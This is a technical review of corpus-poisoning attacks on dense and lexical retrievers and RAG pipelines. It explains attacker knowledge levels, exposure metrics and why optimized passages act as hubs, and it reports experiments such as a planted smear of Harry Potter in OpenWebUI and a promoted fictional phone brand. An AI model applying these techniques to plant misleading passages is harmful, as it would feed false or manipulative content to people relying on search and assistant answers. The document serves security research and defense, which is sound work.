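# Corpus poisoning aimed at predicted user queries: attacks, attacker knowledge and defenses

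## How retrieval picks documents and what an attacker has to guess

Corpus poisoning means adding documents to a corpus, the collection that a search system searches, so that the system returns them for queries the attacker has chosen. A query is the text a user submits to a search system or an AI assistant. Attackers can add documents because many systems fill their corpora from places where outsiders can write, such as Wikipedia, Reddit, open-source documentation and ordinary web pages. The attacker does not alter the user's query or the search software.

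An attacker must plant a document before users submit their queries, so the attacker has to predict what they will ask. The attacker might know the exact wording of one question, or only its topic. The query distribution is the range of queries users are likely to submit and how often each kind occurs. Much of the research on corpus poisoning examines how much an attacker can achieve with only a rough idea of that distribution, what else the attacker must know, and which defenses let fewer planted documents through.

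### From the corpus to the answer

A health insurer might run a medical question service for its members, with a corpus of official leaflets, drug information, journal abstracts, and pages copied from public health sites and a patient forum. Before anyone can search the corpus, software builds an index by cutting each document into passages, converting each passage into a form that a computer can compare quickly, and storing the result. According to OpenAI's documentation, passages in its file search tool are 800 tokens long by default (a token is a word or a piece of one), and neighboring passages overlap by 400 tokens. In research on poisoning, "document" usually means such a passage.

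A member now types "is the flu shot safe in pregnancy". The retriever scores every passage in the corpus against this query and returns the k highest-scoring passages. The operator fixes a small k in advance. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, mostly use ten, because the first page of a Google search commonly shows ten results. OpenWebUI, a chat application they also study, uses three by default.

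A plain search service shows the top k passages on the member's screen, whereas retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) passes them to a language model. The software joins the query, the passages and a standing instruction into one text, and the model writes its answer from that. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) writes the two stages as functions. The retriever computes R(q, D), the top k documents in corpus D for query q, and the model computes the answer F(q, R(q, D), P), where P is the instruction. The corpus affects the answer only through R. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats retrieval as an admission step. A planted text that the retriever never returns cannot affect the answer, however persuasive it is.

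Commercial pipelines often have more stages than this. OpenAI's file search tool rewrites the user's query, splits complicated queries into several searches, and reorders the results before the model gets them. An attacker who knew a member's exact question would therefore still not know what text reaches the retriever.

### Matching words and matching meanings

A lexical retriever scores passages by the query words they contain, usually with a formula named BM25. Rare words count for more than common ones, so in the flu question "pregnancy" adds far more to the score than "is". Each further repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages are marked down somewhat for their length. A leaflet headed "Influenza vaccination for expectant mothers" answers the question well, but its heading shares no words with the question and so adds nothing to the score.

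A dense retriever would probably find that leaflet. It compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. Most of the retrievers that Ben-Tov and Sharif examine use lists of 768 numbers. The system computes the passages' embeddings once, when it builds the index, and the query's embedding when the query arrives. It usually scores each passage against the query by the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, or by the cosine similarity, which does the same after scaling both lists to equal length.

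*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) connects dense retrieval to known results in learning theory and shows that the length of the list of numbers representing each text limits how many different top-k sets the retriever can return. With a large enough corpus, some combinations of passages will never come up together, whatever the user types.

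An attacker targeting a lexical retriever has to guess the words users will type, so "flu shot", "influenza vaccine" and "jab" are separate guesses. A dense retriever maps those phrases close together, so guessing the subject of the question matters more than guessing its exact wording.

Many systems run both keyword and embedding search and merge the two rankings, which is called hybrid search. A common merging rule, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each passage by adding up 1/(c + rank) across the two rankings. Sung and colleagues set c at 60. A passage ranked twentieth on both lists then scores 2/80, or 0.025, and finishes ahead of a passage ranked first on one list and missing from the other, which scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A planted document that matches only on words or only on meaning can therefore lose to a passage that matches moderately well on both. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide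 describes separate, adjustable weights for embedding and keyword search, and an outsider would not normally know how a given operator has set them.

### Poisoned training data and search-engine optimization

The word "poisoning" has an older use in machine learning, for tampering with the examples a model learns from. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, distinguish this from corpus poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the documents that the system searches and leaves the retriever as it was. Poisoned training data does nothing until someone trains a model on it, and its effect stays in the model after the data is gone. A poisoned document, meaning one planted to be retrieved, can work as soon as the insurer's software indexes it. Once the insurer deletes it from the index, the retriever can no longer return it,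 so no retraining is needed.

Corpus poisoning is much harder to separate from search-engine optimization. A clinic that rewrites its vaccination page in the words patients use is also trying to rank higher for predicted queries, and nobody would call that an attack. Zhong and colleagues expect corpus poisoning to become a tool of "black hat" (manipulative) search-engine optimization, and Ben-Tov and Sharif describe their own attack as search-engine optimization throughout. The attacks in this literature are distinguished mostly by their content and intent. The attacker wants a passage to carry a chosen message, such as a false claim or a hidden instruction to a language model, to people whose questions it does not honestly answer. A retriever that scores only text cannot measure intent or truth, so a technique that works for one purpose will often work for the other.

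### What the attacker may or may not know

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) sorts thirteen published attacks by what each assumes about the queries, the retriever, the rest of the corpus and the answering model. These assumptions differ considerably between attacks, and they determine how far a laboratory result applies to a real service.

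Ten of the thirteen attacks assume that the attacker knows the target query. The other three assume only that the query will contain a particular word or phrase, called a trigger. None assumes an attacker who has only a general idea of what users tend to ask about.

An attacker has white-box access to a retriever if they have the model's internal parameters and can compute its scores privately, and black-box access if they do not. White-box access is often realistic because many services run retrievers that anyone can download. Ben-Tov and Sharif count more than 300 million downloads for one of the models they test. Researchers define black-box access differently. Tran and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can submit queries to the retriever and see what it returns, while Zhang and colleagues use it for one who cannot query the retriever at all, which makes the attack much harder.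 Tran and colleagues also describe gray-box access, which falls between white-box and black-box, for example when the attacker develops the attack on a substitute retriever and hopes it also works on the real one.

Researchers usually assume that an attacker can add documents to the corpus but cannot read or delete the existing ones. A planted passage enters the top k for a query only if it outscores the k-th best legitimate passage, and an attacker without read access does not know that score. In the insurer's corpus, the score would probably be high for flu vaccination, which has hundreds of close matches, and low for a rare drug that two passages mention.

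An attacker who wants a document to appear in search results only has to get the retriever to select it. Making an assistant repeat a falsehood also depends on how the answering model handles conflicting passages. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to that model's parameters in any of the thirteen attacks.

### Three levels of knowledge about the queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif divide knowledge of the queries into levels, which they name "Knows All", "Knows What" and "Knows [Almost] Nothing".

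An attacker who "knows all" has the exact list of target queries, and in most earlier work that list has one entry. In the standard case, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants five texts for that question in a database of millions. Against the medical service, this attacker would write only for the exact wording "is the flu shot safe in pregnancy".

An attacker who "knows what" knows the topic users will ask about, such as vaccines, but not their exact queries. The set of possible queries is open-ended, and the attacker has only a small sample, either collected or machine-generated. A fair test therefore uses held-out queries, which played no part in building the attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif concentrate on this level of knowledge and argue that it is the realistic one. Someone spreading a falsehood about a public figure wants to reach anyone who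 asks about that figure, however they phrase the question. Someone targeting an assistant that reads a personal calendar can predict that the user will ask about meetings, but not the exact questions.

An attacker who "knows almost nothing" has no topic and targets every query the system receives, from politics to finance, a problem Zhong and colleagues had already studied. This attacker still gets a sample from the same query distribution. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's set-up, the sample is a random 5 percent (about 25,000) of the training queries in MS MARCO, a public collection of 8.8 million passages and about half a million real search queries. An outsider attacking the insurer's service would have no such sample and would have to use public queries from elsewhere, or invented ones.

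*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the whole field more coarsely. It separates attacks on a fixed set of queries, known in advance, from attacks that seek an aggregate effect over unknown future queries, such as all questions about one person or claim. "Knows All" falls in the fixed category and the other two levels in the aggregate one. In the survey, 31 of the 64 attack papers and two of the 56 defense papers have aggregate targets.

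The aggregate group also includes attacks that extract private documents through repeated questioning, so fewer than 31 papers concern poisoning across a query distribution. The two aggregate defenses both protect private documents from leaking. So among the works that Xu and colleagues selected, which run to April 2026, no defense paper is labeled as addressing poisoning aimed at a range of future queries. An existing filter that its designers tested on known questions may well also catch documents aimed at a topic, but the survey gives little reason to assume so.

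### Exposure, attack success and the size of the attack

Exposure is the share of test queries for which at least one poisoned document is in the top k. With Q for the set of test queries and A for the set of poisoned documents,

$$\text{exposure} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{Top}_k(q) \cap A \neq \emptyset\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the top k for query q contains a poisoned document and 0 otherwise. Suppose the insurer tries 200 vaccine questions and finds a planted passage in the top ten for 130 of them. Exposure is 65 percent. The figure depends on k, so a top-20 result is not comparable with a top-3 result. It also takes no account of rank or number: one planted passage in tenth place counts the same as ten of them filling the page. Sung and colleagues add a further distinction, between exposure to documents aimed at the query in hand and exposure to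 any poisoned document, including one that its author wrote for a different query.

Attack success rate is the share of test queries that produce the answer the attacker wanted. If the insurer's assistant repeats the planted claim for 80 of the 200 questions, the rate is 40 percent. The gap between 65 and 40 percent reflects how the language model used the passages. A model can also produce the attacker's false answer without the planted passages, which is a reason to run the same questions on a clean corpus first. Zhong and colleagues use "attack success rate" for what this report calls exposure, while Zhang and colleagues use it for the content of answers, as judged by a language model.

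The poisoning rate is the share of documents in the corpus that are poisoned. Ten poisoned documents in a corpus of 8.8 million give a rate of about 0.0001 percent. Papers often lead with such rates, which sound alarming because they suggest that a tiny fraction of poisoned documents can compromise the whole corpus.

The poisoning rate is misleading because its denominator includes passages that have nothing to do with the query. Suppose all ten documents concern vaccines. When a member asks about vaccines, they compete with the other passages about vaccines, not with the millions about mortgages, golf and sandwiches. If the corpus had 5,000 passages about vaccines (an invented figure), the ten would make up 0.2 percent of the relevant material, about 1,800 times the headline rate, and they would be competing for ten places. An operator could also halve the poisoning rate by adding 8.8 million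 recipes to the corpus. With a dense retriever, the vaccine results would stay essentially the same, because a passage's score does not depend on what else is in the collection. With BM25, the scores would shift slightly, because the formula takes into account how rare each word is in the corpus.

The number of targeted queries also matters. Of the MS MARCO queries that Ben-Tov and Sharif use, 494 concern vaccines and 123 concern Harry Potter. Adding ten documents aimed at either topic gives the same poisoning rate, but that is one document for about every 49 vaccine queries and one for about every 12 Potter queries.

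Sung and colleagues show that the poisoned share of a corpus can vary widely while the effort per query stays the same. They plant five documents for each target query in SciFact, a corpus of 5,183 scientific documents. The poisoned share is 0.10 percent when they attack one query at a time and 22.45 percent when they attack all 300 test queries at once. They therefore recommend reporting the number of documents per target and the number of targets alongside the corpus share.

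The poisoning rate measures how hard the planted documents are to find by chance. An auditor who read 10,000 passages drawn at random from the 8.8 million would have roughly a 1 percent chance of finding any of the ten.

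## The geometry of matching many queries with one document

An attacker who knows the topic of future queries but not their exact wording needs a document that a dense retriever will return for many possible wordings. Such a document can exist because questions about one topic have similar embeddings. A text whose embedding lies in the middle of them is fairly close to all of them, including those the attacker never saw.

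### The average-similarity objective

Zhong and colleagues looked for the text with the highest average similarity to a sample of queries, and later attacks have often kept that objective. With Q for the sample, e_q for the embedding of query q and e_a for the embedding of the planted text a, the attacker maximizes

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} e_q \cdot e_a = \left(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} e_q\right)\cdot e_a$$

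The two sides are equal because multiplication distributes over addition. The bracket on the right is the average of the query embeddings, so the attacker is looking for a text that matches one vector, however many queries went into it. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original attack with this average instead of the separate queries. This version did slightly worse on two of five retrievers and as well or better on the other three.

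The attacker wants exposure, and average similarity is a proxy for it. Ben-Tov and Sharif derive this proxy from exposure by dropping the score that a planted document has to beat, which their attacker cannot see, and summing the similarities instead.

Substituting average similarity for exposure can be misleading. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 for every query. A document with similarity 0.75 to every query has an exposure of 100 percent. A document with similarity 1.0 to half of the queries and 0.6 to the rest has a higher average, 0.80, but an exposure of only 50 percent. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's runs, though, exposure on held-out queries closely tracked average similarity.

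### A narrow topic and all topics at once

How well one vector can match many queries depends on how alike the queries are. Take n query embeddings, each scaled to length 1, and let r be the mean cosine between pairs of them. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.) The squared length of their sum is n, from each vector multiplied by itself, plus n(n − 1)r, from the pairs. Dividing the sum by n gives the average vector, whose length is

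$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}}$$

This length is also the highest mean cosine that any vector can have with the queries. A unit-length vector's mean cosine with the queries is its dot product with the average vector, which is largest when the two point the same way.

Suppose that 100 questions about vaccines have a mean pairwise cosine, r, of 0.64. Their average direction then has a mean cosine of about 0.80 with them. For 100 questions on unrelated subjects, r might be 0.09, which lowers that figure to about 0.31. If a legitimate document typically scores 0.70, the ideal planted document outscores it on the vaccine questions but scores far below it on the mixed set. The two score equally when r is about 0.49. Collecting more sample queries hardly changes these results, since the formula approaches the square root of r as n grows.

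This is an idealized illustration with invented numbers, but a threshold of 0.70 is realistic for some systems. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) put the similarity needed to enter the top ten at about 0.68 for the retriever BGE-large. In a real corpus the threshold varies from query to query, and a document with a high average similarity can still miss some queries.

An attacker who wants to reach queries on every topic can plant more documents and aim each at a group of similar queries, so that r is higher within each group. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that maximizing exposure with a fixed number of documents is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves such a problem efficiently in every case, so attackers use approximations.

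### Why the middle attracts so many neighbors

A hub is a point that is a near neighbor of very many other points. In 2010, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović described hubness, the tendency for hubs to appear, as a general feature of high-dimensional data, so hubs also occur in collections that nobody has attacked.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, explain why the center of a collection makes a strong hub. When points are scattered at random around a center in a space with many dimensions, two points usually lie in nearly perpendicular directions from it, so the squared distance between them is about twice the squared distance from either to the center. The center is then closer to each point than the other points are, by a factor of about 1.4. With few dimensions, some points still have close neighbors by chance, but with hundreds,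 distances vary so little that this rarely happens. In simulations with 10 dimensions, the center was almost never a point's nearest neighbor, while in some runs with 1,000 dimensions it always was.

The center is also nearly empty in the real collections they examined. A vector planted there has few rivals.

The effect weakens as a collection grows and covers more topics. Li, Zhou and colleagues added planted vectors equal to about 1 percent of the collection. Vectors placed around a single global center filled about 30 percent of top-ten places. Vectors spread over the centers of thousands of clusters filled roughly 80 percent, according to the paper's summary. Its detailed results vary more, from about 30 percent on MS MARCO with two of the three retrievers to 81 percent on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. As in the vaccine example, a center works well for queries that resemble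 one another.

These percentages are weak evidence of what someone posting on the insurer's patient forum could do, because the attacker in this study puts vectors directly into the database without having to find texts that produce them. One percent is also a lot of documents. In a corpus the size of MS MARCO, it would be 88,000.

### Embeddings in a narrow cone

If a retriever spread its embeddings evenly in all directions, the embeddings of two unrelated texts would be almost perpendicular. With 768 numbers per embedding, their cosine would typically be within about 0.04 of zero. Many models instead crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, which is known as anisotropy. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites measurements by Ethayarajh from 2019, in which the language models BERT and GPT-2 produced similar embeddings for two random sentences. Later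 work, however, found clusters inside the cone where embeddings are more evenly spread.

Retrievers differ widely in how much queries on different topics point in the same direction. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, compared the average direction of each topic's queries with the average direction of all queries. The mean cosine was 0.47 for MiniLM, a small and very popular retriever, 0.86 for BGE-large and 0.96 for E5-large. When the cosine is high, a document aimed at one topic also matches queries on others. In a simulation on BGE-large, a vector that reached the top ten for 93 percent of one topic's queries also did so for 21 percent of a broad set of queries. When the researchers reduced the rate on the broad set to 1 percent, the rate on the target topic fell to 25 percent.

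When embeddings lie in a narrow cone, all queries resemble one another, and both planted and legitimate documents score higher. If every embedding in the all-topics example is given a shared component that makes up half of its squared length, the ideal planted document rises from 0.31 to 0.74 and the legitimate one from 0.70 to 0.85. The planted document still scores lower, but by 0.11 instead of 0.39. Part of that narrowing is only a change of scale, because the shared component halves all differences between scores. Halving alone would have left a gap of about 0.19, so the cone does help the attacker here, though by less than the raw cosines suggest.

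The measurements mostly agree. Among retrievers that score by cosine, Ben-Tov and Sharif found the more anisotropic ones easier to attack. One planted document per topic reached about 43 percent of held-out queries on E5 (a smaller version than the one above) and 12 percent on MiniLM. This correlation rests on very few models, because only five of their nine main retrievers use cosine. E5 also has nearly five times as many parameters as MiniLM and embeddings twice as long. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open whether anisotropy makes retrievers easier to attack, but suggest training them to spread their embeddings more evenly.

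Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tried training of that kind in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* and found no consistent gain in robustness. Across their eight retrievers, the average cosine between texts was the clearest predictor of how much typos and other surface changes in a query hurt the results. Sensitivity to such changes is a different weakness from vulnerability to poisoning. They conclude that the average cosine is more useful as a warning sign than as a training target.

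Ben-Tov and Sharif measure anisotropy by how similar random texts are. Li, Zhou and colleagues use the word for embeddings that vary much more in some directions than in others around their center, and in their equations strong anisotropy of this kind weakens the hub. The two findings do not conflict, because embeddings can lie in a narrow cone and still fill it evenly.

An operator who picks a retriever for its accuracy will not notice any of this. E5 was the most accurate on MS MARCO of the nine retrievers in Ben-Tov and Sharif's study. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) likewise found that crowding among embeddings did little harm to retrieval when it came from repeating the same text, but a lot when it came from joining texts with different meanings.

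### Vector length and the dot product

Up to this point all vectors have had length 1, as they effectively do under cosine scoring. Dot-product scoring keeps the lengths:

$$e_q \cdot e_a = \|e_q\| \, \|e_a\| \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. The query's length multiplies every document's score equally and so does not affect the ranking. The document's length does. A document with an embedding twice as long gets twice the score at the same angle.

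Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas measured these lengths on ArguAna, a collection of 8,674 arguments. With the retriever Contriever, planted passages averaged 8.51 and normal ones 1.69. At five times the length, a planted passage needs a cosine of only 0.14 to match a normal passage at 0.70. Even the all-topics document, at 0.31, would score well above the normal passage. With Dragon+, another dot-product retriever, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65, so the planted passage needs a cosine of about 0.65, close to the 0.70 it would need under cosine scoring.

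Ben-Tov and Sharif report that dot-product retrievers are generally more vulnerable, and that attacks succeed more often on those where the embedding vectors of planted passages become longer. The first claim depends heavily on two versions of Contriever. The other two dot-product retrievers they tested, ANCE and mMPNet, were less vulnerable to a single planted document per topic than E5 and Arctic, which use cosine similarity.

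How much a text can increase the length of its embedding seems to matter more. ANCE ends with a normalization layer, which probably leaves little room for that. When Ben-Tov and Sharif optimized a passage for one known query, its score on ANCE rose by only 3 percent over the plain malicious message, from 698 to 719. On Contriever it rose more than sevenfold, from 0.46 to 3.45, though some of that came from a better angle. This evidence is also correlational, and they do not know why some models allow such long embeddings and others do not.

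### The simulated ideal attack

Ben-Tov and Sharif also estimate how well an attack would work if a planted document's embedding exactly matched the average query embedding. They compute that average, or one for each group of queries if the attacker has several documents, and rank it as if it were a document's embedding. Then they count the held-out queries for which it reaches the top ten. This skips the search for a matching text, the part of a real attack that takes the most computation, so they could estimate the effect of 1,000 planted documents aimed at all topics, when the largest such attack they ran had 100. The insurer could use the same calculation to compare retrievers on its own members' questions without creating any harmful documents.

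The result estimates a retriever's worst case but is not a strict upper limit, because the simulated vector maximizes average similarity and another vector might have higher exposure. With dot-product scoring, a longer vector always does better, so the simulation also needs a length limit. Ben-Tov and Sharif used the length of the 99th-percentile legitimate passage. Real attacks on Contriever used longer vectors and outperformed the simulation.

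The estimate can also be too high, because there may be no text with the ideal embedding. A retriever assigns one vector to each text, and there are only finitely many texts of a given length, so most points in the embedding space correspond to no text. Changing a word makes the embedding jump. For a single target query, the query itself is a nearly ideal text. But the average embedding of a hundred vaccine questions is not the embedding of any of them, and it may lie in a region that contains no ordinary sentence's embedding. The attacker's text must also carry a message, which restricts the choice further.

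Images are easier to steer than text because software can alter them in very small steps. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes an experiment by Tingwei Zhang and colleagues in which a single hub ranked first for 84 percent of test queries in text-to-image search.

*When Global Gating Is Enough* reports an average cosine of 0.864 between its optimized texts and the ideal vectors, and the texts were not fluent language. In the vaccine example, that shortfall would lower the planted document's mean cosine from 0.80 to 0.69, just under the legitimate document's 0.70. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, optimized texts aimed at single queries reached a cosine of 0.771, compared with about 0.98 for ideal vectors, but they still cleared the top-ten threshold of 0.68.

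Some of this shortfall comes from the search method rather than the limits of language. Ben-Tov and Sharif's method reached cosine similarities of about 0.97 for single queries on both E5 and MiniLM. With ten texts aimed at a topic, it achieved most of the simulated attack's exposure on every retriever the pair tested.

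## Laboratory attacks with full access to the retriever

An attacker with full access to a retriever can measure how close a text is to the average query embedding and keep revising the text until the similarity stops rising. Researchers usually also give this attacker a large sample of real queries and assume that the operator will index whatever the attacker submits. Few real attackers have all three advantages. Researchers use these experiments to find out how badly a retriever can fail, which varies greatly between retrievers.

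### The first attack on unseen queries

Before 2023, attacks on search systems mostly edited a passage so that it ranked higher for one query or a few. Zhong and colleagues wanted passages that would be retrieved for questions the attacker had never seen. They tested the attack on MS MARCO and on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google questions with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The attacker received the training queries, about 133,000 for NQ and 533,000 for MS MARCO. Zhong and colleagues then measured how often the attacker's passages appeared in the top 20 results for separate test queries.

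On Contriever, one planted passage reached the top 20 for 84 percent of NQ test queries and 75 percent of MS MARCO queries. On two versions of DPR, an early dense retriever, one passage reached the top 20 for at most 0.1 percent of queries, and on ANCE for 1 percent. Contriever was trained on unlabeled text, while DPR and ANCE were trained on questions paired with passages that answer them.

With 50 passages, exposure rose to between 19 and 34 percent on NQ and between 12 and 16 percent on MS MARCO for DPR and ANCE. Zhong and colleagues also report results for 500 passages on NQ, where the attack reached at least half of the queries on all five retrievers in the main comparison. Five hundred passages are less than 0.02 percent of that corpus, but each one needs its own run on a graphics processor, so the attack takes about 500 times as much computing as the single-passage version.

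A sixth retriever, ColBERT, stores a separate vector for every token instead of one vector per text. Fifty passages of the usual length (50 tokens) reached 11.5 percent of NQ queries on it, and 250-token passages reached 20.1 percent.

None of these passages carried a message. When Zhong and colleagues made passages open with a fixed false claim about the government, exposure on Contriever fell from 84 to 12 percent with one passage and from 98 to 60 percent with ten. The headline figures therefore apply to an attacker who wants to clutter the search results, not to one who wants to spread a particular falsehood.

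The 50 passages built from NQ questions also worked on subjects the attacker had not targeted. When they were added to other corpora, at least one appeared in the results for 94 percent of questions about finance, 90 percent of questions about COVID-19 and 76 percent of queries in a collection of scientific papers. To test whether overlap between the old and new questions explained this, Zhong and colleagues added, for each test query, only the passage that worked best on the most similar training question. The figure for the scientific papers dropped to 25 percent, so most of the effect had come from passages aimed at quite different questions. They ran this test only on Contriever, and the unusually long embeddings it gives planted passages probably explain much of the result.

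### Smaller corpora and a repeat of the experiment

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) replaced part of the random search in Zhong and colleagues' original attack with a more systematic search. With one passage on ANCE, the new attack reached 81 percent of NQ queries, compared with the 1 percent that Zhong and colleagues had reported. Most of that difference comes from the corpus. Su and colleagues tested on a random sample of 10,000 passages, about one in 270 of the full NQ corpus, and the original attack reached 66 percent on the same sample. A sample that small contains few good matches for any question, so an adversarial passage can be retrieved with a lower similarity score.

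Their results also cast doubt on whether attacks on retrievers other than Contriever transfer as well between subjects. The ANCE passage reached 81 percent of NQ queries and 78 percent of questions from the website Quora, but only 6 percent of finance questions. The Contriever passage reached 93 percent of NQ queries and still reached 65 percent of finance questions.

In 2025 Li and colleagues reran the original code on the full corpora, using several random starting points where feasible, and confirmed the main pattern. One passage on Contriever reached 80 percent of NQ queries, compared with 84 percent in the original, and 50 passages on ANCE reached 34.5 percent, compared with 34.3 percent. DPR was somewhat harder to attack than in the original. Their faster version, which targets the average query embedding, cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes.

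One result, for Contriever-MS (a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO), did not match. Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.5 percent exposure with one passage on NQ, while Li and colleagues got 48.4 percent from the same code. Li and colleagues suspected a misprint and wrote to Zhong and colleagues, but had received no reply when they published. The cause is still unknown, though a single misprint would not explain the difference, because all six reproduced figures for this retriever are higher than the originals, in one case 95 percent against 35.

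Some of the reproduced numbers are also less precise than they look. The five single-run results on MS MARCO (97.7, 95.3, 4.7, 25.6 and 11.6 percent) are all multiples of 1/43. This suggests a test set of 43 queries, although the paper lists 6,980. If so, each query changes the result by 2.3 points, and the NQ figures are more reliable. Results for single-passage attacks also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points for the faster version on Contriever and NQ.

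Li and colleagues then tested an attacker who had no queries but needed a copy of the corpus. The attacker targeted the average embedding of groups of documents. Contriever and Contriever-MS still returned planted passages for more than 80 percent of queries when those passages made up 0.01 percent of the corpus. The attack had hardly any effect on DPR and Dragon+, even at 0.5 percent. The two corpora were small, with 8,674 and about 57,600 documents, so 0.01 percent was roughly one passage in the first and six in the second.

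### Nine retrievers at three levels of knowledge

Ben-Tov and Sharif made the test more realistic. Every planted passage had to open with a fixed message, such as a hostile remark about the topic, and the attack succeeded on a query only if a planted passage ranked in the top ten results from the full MS MARCO corpus. The attacker also had to submit text. Zhong and colleagues had assumed that an attacker could give the retriever a sequence of tokens directly, but some sequences change when software converts them to text and back. Under the stricter rules, the original attack with 100 passages succeeded on only 4 percent of general MS MARCO queries with Contriever as the retriever.

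Their own attack performed much better. When the attacker knew the exact query, one passage per query was enough to rank first for all 50 queries on each of nine retrievers. The attacker's message alone never reached the top ten. Adding the query after the message, an old trick from web search, got it into the top ten for between 31 and 96 percent of queries, depending on the retriever. Even a crude attack therefore often works when the attacker knows the exact query.

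To test an attacker who knows only the topic, Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics from the MS MARCO queries, gave the attacker half of the queries on each and tested on the other half. With ten passages, the crude method fell to about 1 percent on average, and the original attack averaged 16 percent. They also tried to reach all topics at once, with a sample of 25,000 general queries and up to 100 passages. The table gives exposure in the top ten on held-out queries, in percent.

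| Retriever | Known topic, 1 passage | Known topic, 10 passages | All topics, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.9 | 100.0 | 93.6 |
| Contriever-MS | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 |
| Arctic | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| E5 | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 |
| ANCE | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 |
| mMPNet | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 |
| GTR-T5 | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| MiniLM | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| aMPNet | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 |

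Ten passages on a known topic reached more than half of the held-out queries on six of the nine retrievers. An individual could do the computing, since each passage took up to about an hour on a gaming graphics card, or up to about ten hours for all ten.

Reaching all topics is much harder. Ben-Tov and Sharif summarize the last column as 5 to 20 percent for most retrievers, but only four of the nine fall in that range. The two versions of Contriever are far above it and three retrievers are below it, two of them under 1 percent. The corpus matters here too. On NQ, the same number of inserted passages reached 45 percent of general queries on E5, almost five times the MS MARCO figure. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the difference to the more varied queries in MS MARCO. NQ also has less than a third as many passages, which may have helped the attack.

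People ask about the price of an iPhone in much the same words, so Ben-Tov and Sharif checked whether the topic results depend on near-duplicate queries. They repeated two of the tests on the 30 percent of held-out queries least similar to anything in the attacker's sample. Exposure fell from 64 to 57 percent for iPhones and from 72 to 59 percent for mortgages, which suggests that similar wording helped the attacker but that most of the effect remained without it.

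Some topics are much easier to attack than others, and it is not clear why. On Qwen3, a retriever built on a large language model, ten poisoned passages reached 74 percent of held-out queries about Harry Potter but 29 percent of those about sandwiches, although the two topics have almost the same number of queries. Newer retrievers were also vulnerable, with averages over all eight topics of 43 percent on Qwen3, 53 percent on GTE-ModernBERT and 20 percent on Stella.

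### A chat application and a fictional phone

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried their passages on OpenWebUI, a self-hosted chat application. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books as its corpus and kept the default settings, with MiniLM as the retriever and three passages per question. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. They inserted ten passages, unchanged from the MS MARCO experiment, at random points in the first book. These passages carried a message calling Harry Potter a self-absorbed hero who did not deserve his fame. The application then split the books into pieces by its own rules, so a planted passage often shared a piece with ordinary text from the story.

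The application retrieved a piece of text with the planted message for 13 of 20 questions about Harry's character (65 percent), and its answers to seven of the 20 (35 percent) turned negative about him. Without the optimized text, it retrieved the same message for one question, and no answers changed. With the clean books, no answer was negative.

The test shows that passages built for one corpus can still work when moved to another and preprocessed by someone else, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often this happens. With 20 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 41 to 85 percent for the 65 percent result and about 15 to 59 percent for the 35 percent result. The questions, which GPT-4 wrote, also suited the message well; one asked whether Harry Potter is egotistic. The seven novels also contain far fewer competing passages than a web-scale corpus.

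In a second case study, Ben-Tov and Sharif tested whether the attack could promote a product that faces competition. They invented a phone brand and promoted it with ten adversarial passages in MS MARCO, where more than 100,000 passages already mention Apple or its products. They also added 200 passages advertising rival phones, some of which directly answered the kinds of questions buyers ask. On E5, the invented brand appeared in the top ten for 76 percent of held-out shopping questions. Ten ordinary advertisements had not put it in the top ten for any of them. Established brands appeared almost as often as before, with the iPhone falling from 77.5 to 75 percent, because a planted passage takes only one of the ten places.

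### How Contriever skewed the early estimates

Zhong and colleagues obtained their most striking numbers on Contriever, the only retriever on which they tested other subject areas and the fixed false claim. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, later work on poisoning RAG systems, including *PoisonedRAG*, also relied on it. Contriever is unusually easy to attack. Su and colleagues made a passage by changing words at random and keeping the changes that helped. It appeared in the results for 80 percent of NQ queries on Contriever, but only 2 percent on one version of DPR.

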